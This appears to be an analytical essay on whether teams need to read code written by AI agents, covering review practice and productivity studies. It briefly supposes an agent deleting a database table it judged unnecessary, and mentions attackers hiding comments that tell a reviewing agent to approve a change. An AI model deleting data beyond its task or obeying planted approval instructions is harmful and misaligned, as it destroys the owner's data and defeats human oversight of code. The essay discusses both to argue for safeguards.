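Bugs are more urgent in a live system than in a prototype because they affect users. *The Show Is Happening Right Now and Nothing Works* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an evening in March when Meiklejohn, who runs an app for people who follow concerts, opened it during a show. The button for saying whether you were at the venue or following from home did nothing. The live display on the phone's lock screen, which had worked for 20 shows, didn't start. While users filed bug reports, Meiklejohn set up two laptops and spent about two and a half hours debugging with Claude Code.

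Claude first read the code instead of testing the running app, which Meiklejohn considers a mistake. The incident illustrates why a team might want someone who already understands the code. It is poor evidence about code review, because careful reading beforehand might not have caught a fault that appeared only during a show.

A live failure can also happen when the code is fine. Suppose the shop gives its agent the password to the customer database so that it can investigate a slow page, and the agent deletes a table of old orders as unnecessary. The deletion isn't in any pull request, so even a developer who reads every code change won't see it. The agent had more access than it needed, and the shop could prevent the problem by giving it a copy of the database or read-only access.

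If the agent instead writes a refund function that pays some customers twice, limited permissions may not help, because the shop's software has to be able to send refunds. A reviewer or a good test could catch the mistake. The shop could also cap how much the software can refund in an hour, which would limit the damage if both missed it.

The two causes can combine. If an agent can write and deploy code without approval, a mistake can reach customers before anyone has had a chance to read the code. PostHog lists restricted permissions and isolated environments among the requirements for a factory where no one reads the code, and would still have people decide on high-risk changes. Teams therefore need to restrict an agent more when they read less of its code.

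### Whether agents can do the reviewing

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that agents should replace people as the standard reviewers. He bases the argument on earlier research and presents no new experiment.

Developers review code to find defects, enforce a consistent style, pass on knowledge and keep the team aware of what is changing. Monperrus thinks agents can serve all these purposes. They can read the whole file, its history and its tests, while a human reviewer often sees only the changed lines. They can also fix a problem, rerun the tests and explain code changes to the rest of the team.

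The paper's criticism of human review is stronger than its case for agents. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, and a change often waits more than a day for a response. Yet reviewers seldom find deep logical errors, according to research at Microsoft that Monperrus cites. They mostly comment on style, small improvements and the purpose of a change.

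Agents make this worse by producing more code than people can check. A tired reviewer sees that the tests pass and the code looks plausible, and approves it. Monperrus concludes that having agents write and people review gives a false sense of security while slowing everything down. This also makes the high acceptance rates of agent-written code hard to interpret. Monperrus and his colleagues cite a count in which projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests from Claude Code, but some of those approvals may have come from people who barely looked at the code.

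It doesn't follow that an agent would do better. Much of Monperrus's evidence is about how well agents fix bugs, including scores above 80% on SWE-Bench. Writing a patch that passes tests is a different skill from finding faults in someone else's patch, and maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, reviewing agents often skipped some of the files. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, although Monperrus describes agents' reviews as deterministic.

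The same research on human review can also support keeping human reviewers. Monperrus reports that review is mainly valuable for passing on knowledge and improving maintainability, and Horthy thinks maintainability is where agents are weakest. If both are right, replacing people would remove the part of review that works. Monperrus answers that teams should protect the architecture through design documents and separate architecture reviews, since reviewers of individual changes rarely consider it anyway. HumanLayer now does something quite similar, but also reads the code.

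A second design decision can go unnoticed in an ordinary change, though. The shop's export button was too minor for an architecture meeting, but that change introduced the second date function. A reviewer who knew the invoice page could have caught it, and so could an agent if someone had thought to tell it to search for similar functions.

Horthy doubts that agents that review code can solve the general problem, arguing that a model that could recognize good code would probably have written it in the first place. That argument goes too far, because checking code can be easier than writing it. Yan and colleagues improved their results by having one copy of a model test another copy's work. However, their tester could run the software, and no comparable test shows whether a design will be easy to change next year.

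Monperrus recognises that a reviewer from the same family of models as the writer may share its blind spots, and proposes using several different reviewers that must all agree. If each of three reviewers misses 20% of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of them (0.2³). But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, the three together will miss about 10%, and adding more reviewers will hardly help.

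An attacker can also hide instructions in a comment or other text in the code, telling the reviewing agent to approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this. It matters most for open-source projects, where strangers can submit code.

The proposal is less radical than its title suggests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person is legally responsible. People would also step in when an agent was uncertain. Monperrus and Horthy disagree mainly about the remaining changes, such as adding ordinary features and reorganising existing code. Monperrus would let agents approve these, while Horthy thinks they are the changes through which a codebase gradually deteriorates.

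### Deciding what to read

Horthy suggests weighing the "expected pain" of each change, which is how likely the agent is to get it wrong multiplied by how hard the mistake will be to fix. Here are some invented figures for the shop.

| Change | Chance of a mistake | Time to put it right later | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colour for a button | 20% | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Spreadsheet export | 10% | 4 hours | 24 minutes |
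| Refund calculation | 5% | 80 hours | 4 hours |

If a half-hour review catches half of the mistakes, it saves 30 seconds on the colour, 12 minutes on the export and two hours on the refunds. Only the refund review is worth the time, although that change is the least likely to contain a mistake. If many later features will build on the export, its estimate is probably too low. These estimates also count only developers' time and leave out the money and goodwill the shop loses when a refund is wrong.

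The best evidence for reading every change is the two-week log, whose author caught bad solutions that seemed to work. Reading every change suits new or unusual problems, where the person knows much better than the agent what a good solution looks like. It stops working once there is more code than anyone can read attentively. Reading a large finished program is especially slow. Joe Ruscio, Horthy's interviewer on the Heavybit podcast, describes experienced founders who had Claude generate their server configuration in a day. They expected to review it in another day or two, but spent three weeks taking it apart and ended up with about a fifth of the original code.

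That experience favours reviewing the design before the code is written. *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* (Morris, 2026) recommends that people build and manage the process in which agents work, rather than check every line or leave the agents alone. The engineer Osmani similarly wants people to use their judgement on the system's purpose and structure beforehand, and on the evidence and risks afterwards. This advice comes from experience, and Morris, Osmani and Horthy offer no controlled comparison. A good plan also doesn't prevent the most common failure in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, in which an agent breaks an unrelated feature. Catching such failures requires regression tests, whatever people read.

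How much code a team can leave unread may depend on the state of the codebase. *Designing Software for Software Factories* warns against starting a new product this way, because agents have no established patterns to follow and early attempts produced bloated code that people understood less and less. It is better to begin with a well-designed existing codebase. Horthy likewise lets agents work with little supervision in parts of HumanLayer's code that have good examples nearby. In the shop, a team might read the first two export features closely and only glance at the tenth.

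Checking only outcomes is easiest to justify when a mistake would do little harm or a precise check exists. A throwaway conversion script meets the first condition, and the shop's stock report meets the second because it has a reference program. On current evidence, the checkout doesn't qualify. StrongDM's experience suggests that a skilled team with a large computing budget can rely on outcome checks for more of its code than this, but HumanLayer's suggests that a team may not know for several months whether it is reading too little.

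Bejar argues that teams should choose where to spend their review time instead of spreading it evenly, and should measure before they cut back. The shop could do this by continuing to read a random sample of the changes it has decided to skip. Even if developers read 30 of these changes and find no serious faults, as many as one in ten of the unread changes could still contain one.

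## Counting finished software instead of faster coding

Besides writing code, developers spend hours reading it, deciding what to build, fitting the pieces together and repairing what breaks. A coding agent can therefore make writing code much faster without making the project much shorter.

In an invented project for the online shop, coding takes 40% of the time, and review and repair take 20%. The columns show each part as a share of the original total.

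| Part of the project | Before | Coding four times faster | Review and repair grow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to build, integration, release | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Coding | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Review and repair | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Total | 100% | 70% | 85% |

If coding takes a share *c* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the project takes 1 − *c* + *c*/*s* of its former time. Here that is 70%, and even instant coding would only reduce it to 60%. If the extra code also needs more checking and fixing, the project takes 85%. The gain would disappear if review and repair grew to 50% of the former time.

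The example assumes one person does everything in sequence. When an agent codes overnight, the developer can use the freed time for a second project, so the shop may finish more projects even if each one takes nearly as long as before. But the same developer then has to review both projects.

### METR's trial and its update

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with sixteen experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

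Earlier experiments had found gains, and *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two of them. In the first, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster. The second involved 4,867 developers at three large companies and found an average gain of 26%, but senior developers who knew their codebase, the kind METR studied, gained little or nothing.

The 2025 result says little about today's agents, but it is still a good reason to distrust a developer's impression of having saved time.

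METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

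METR's researchers think AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but they call their data very weak evidence about how much. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, probably in part because the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it.

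Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it cuts the total from 40 hours to 30, or by 25%. If the developer leaves three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the measured total drops from 28 hours to 24, or by 14%.

A reanalysis of the data fits this account. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they had most reason to hold back from the experiment.

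Some developers also couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was running. That problem gets worse as agents need less attention. If an agent works on the shop's returns system from Friday to Monday and the developer spends two hours on it, the time taken could be recorded as two hours or as the whole weekend.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey instead. Participants' median estimates were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with it. These were different people, and value isn't the same as speed, but the comparison gives some reason to doubt the survey estimates. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey,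 perhaps because they remembered the trial's results.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records include developers who would never volunteer for an experiment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the Cursor adoption study, analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief ordered engineers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

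The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI's share of that increase is less certain. The researchers used difference-in-differences again, but compared developers instead of projects. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its former level with continued use. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once, and the data can't show whether better models or something else caused it. Two stricter statistical methods gave an average effect of only 14% to 18%, which could be due to chance. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

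The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come just from developers splitting their work into smaller pull requests to reach the target, though some of the extra lines may be wordier code. Developers also worked only about one extra day a month. The results are less encouraging for large, old projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, but the smaller increase wasn't statistically significant.

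Review didn't keep up. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

If people still reviewed 89% of pull requests in early 2025, about 11 of every 100 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review. So nobody but the author had looked at about nine times as many changes, and the author may not have read them closely either.

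Careful review also stayed slow. Before the surge, nine out of ten pull requests with written comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company sped up overall by sending a smaller share of changes through this kind of review.

Other organisations show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on pull requests in early 2024. The figure was 46% for pull requests with no trace of AI, so reviewers were paying less attention to both kinds.

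### What reversions can miss

So much less human review could let more bad changes through, so he and colleagues counted reversions, which are changes that undo an earlier change. The share of pull requests that were reversions fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that they can't tell much from it about maintainability.

Reversions are a poor way to detect slow decline. A developer reverts a change when it causes obvious trouble soon after release and removing it is easier than fixing it. The shop's second date function causes no trouble for months. By the time somebody notices it, several features depend on it, so nobody will revert the original change. HumanLayer archived its whole codebase, which wouldn't have counted as a reversion either.

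The number of reverted changes can also grow while their share stays the same. If the shop used to revert 2 of 100 changes and now reverts 4 of 200, the share is still 2%, but customers run into twice as many failures. At the company, reversions per developer rose 1.4-fold while pull requests rose 1.8-fold.

The study may also have ended too early to show serious problems from unread code. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose fastest after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, about five months later. Horthy thinks unread code takes three to six months to become a serious problem.

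He and colleagues ran a second check. In the week after a pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository if the pull request was AI-labelled than if it wasn't. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so people who used AI may simply have been busier. The researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

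Counts of bugs and incidents, like those Horthy cites from Faros AI, look worse. By May 2026, Faros data on 22,000 developers showed both growing several times faster than individual gains, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. Faros sells software for tracking such measures, and AI may not be the only cause of the increases.

The shop could measure maintainability more directly by timing a similar small change, such as adding a column to a report, every few months. If that takes one hour in January and three in June, the code has become harder to work with, regardless of how many changes were reverted.

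### From commits to releases and downloads

A merged pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain from AI through to releases, the packaged versions of a program that developers publish for others to use. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal records of who used GitHub Copilot. They identified users of other tools from traces in public code, such as the configuration file that Claude Code reads.

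Developers often adopt a tool just before a busy period, which makes the tool look more effective than it is. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active, and had opened a pull request, at the same time the year before. They used the previous year because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

The estimated effect is the adopter's percentage change minus the matched developer's, so it also includes the effect of anything else that changed between the two years. As a check, the researchers applied the method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an estimated effect of 23%, some of which may be real. Agents that work alongside a developer had an estimated effect of 109%, so a bias of 23% wouldn't explain most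 of it.

The gains shrank at almost every step towards a finished product. These are the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

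The last column adds up separate estimates for three kinds of tool, which come from different groups of developers. The third kind, agents that work on their own, accounts for 34 points of the 180% rise in commits but adds nothing to releases, because those agents couldn't publish one. Without them, the gap is still large, with commits up 145% and releases up 30%.

The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output. A team that publishes a new version every month may keep to that schedule but put twice as much into each version, so the count would stay the same although users got more.

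Company data help here because they include private software and count completed work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms. In the August version of their paper, adopting agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of completed tasks and projects rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the results rule out a rise of more than 12%. The tasks didn't seem to get bigger either. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. Chen and Stratton updated the paper on 14 November with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reads the new version as further evidence that agents produce code faster than people can read it.

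Demirer and his co-authors also looked at whether people used the new software. Developers had been adding 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store, and by April 2026 they were adding about 100,000. The number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level, and Google Play's long decline in new apps ended. Yet total use of each month's new releases, measured by ratings or downloads in their first three months, was flat or falling in all three stores. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

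Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps mostly aren't reaching users. Their figures allow a slightly more favorable reading, because if the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that found at least a small audience would still have grown by a third.

### Whether the gap will close

One explanation for the gap is that people still do the later stages by hand, in which case it should narrow as agents take over more of them. Demirer and colleagues built a model of this. If one stage produces *A* times as much as before and people put the same effort into the next stage, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

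(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents come from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work done on that code. Doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 43%, and unlimited code raises it by only 59%. After five such stages, from lines of code to releases, unlimited code would yield about 9% more releases.

That is close to the 10% measured for autocomplete because the researchers fitted the model to those results. For agents that work alongside a developer, the model predicts much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than developers had. For agents that work on their own, its prediction is about right for commits but far too low for pull requests. The predictions are probably low because agents also help with the later stages. The model also keeps human effort at each stage fixed, while a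 developer who has stopped writing code can spend more time on review.

Some evidence suggests that the bottleneck can ease. The effect on releases doubled from autocomplete to agents, and the agents in the study date from 2025. Developers are also already handing some of the review to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of those surveyed used AI to help understand pull requests, and between 13% and 23% let it write review comments on its own. But whether agents can review well enough is still in dispute, and a company can also speed up by checking less. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can clear such bottlenecks as long as the work doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Much of what a good reviewer contributes is that kind of knowledge, such as remembering that the shop's payment provider is slow.

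The other explanation is that much of the new code isn't worth having, in which case faster review wouldn't help. The best evidence for this comes from the app stores, but usage could be flat for other reasons. People have limited time for apps, and a good new one may be hard to find among 100,000 others. Download counts also leave out software that a business builds for itself, such as the shop's returns system, which could still save the staff a day's work every week.

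Both explanations are probably partly right, and they apply to different stages. Slow review can explain why so little of the extra code reaches a release, but not why people ignore released apps. Chen and Stratton's count of completed projects would be a good measure to watch. If companies let agents do more of the reviewing and then complete more projects without more incidents, review was the main obstacle. If pull requests go through faster but the number of completed projects stays flat, the obstacle is somewhere else, perhaps in deciding what to build.

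The shop can do this accounting for a single project. Suppose the returns system would have taken a developer 160 hours to write by hand. With the agent, the developer spends 30 hours on the specification and test cases, 25 on review and 35 on repairs over the next six months. The agent has saved 70 hours of the developer's time, before counting the cost of running it. That saving is the same even if the agent finished the coding in one weekend. If hardly any customers choose store credit, the hours spent on that feature were wasted, even if there were few of them.
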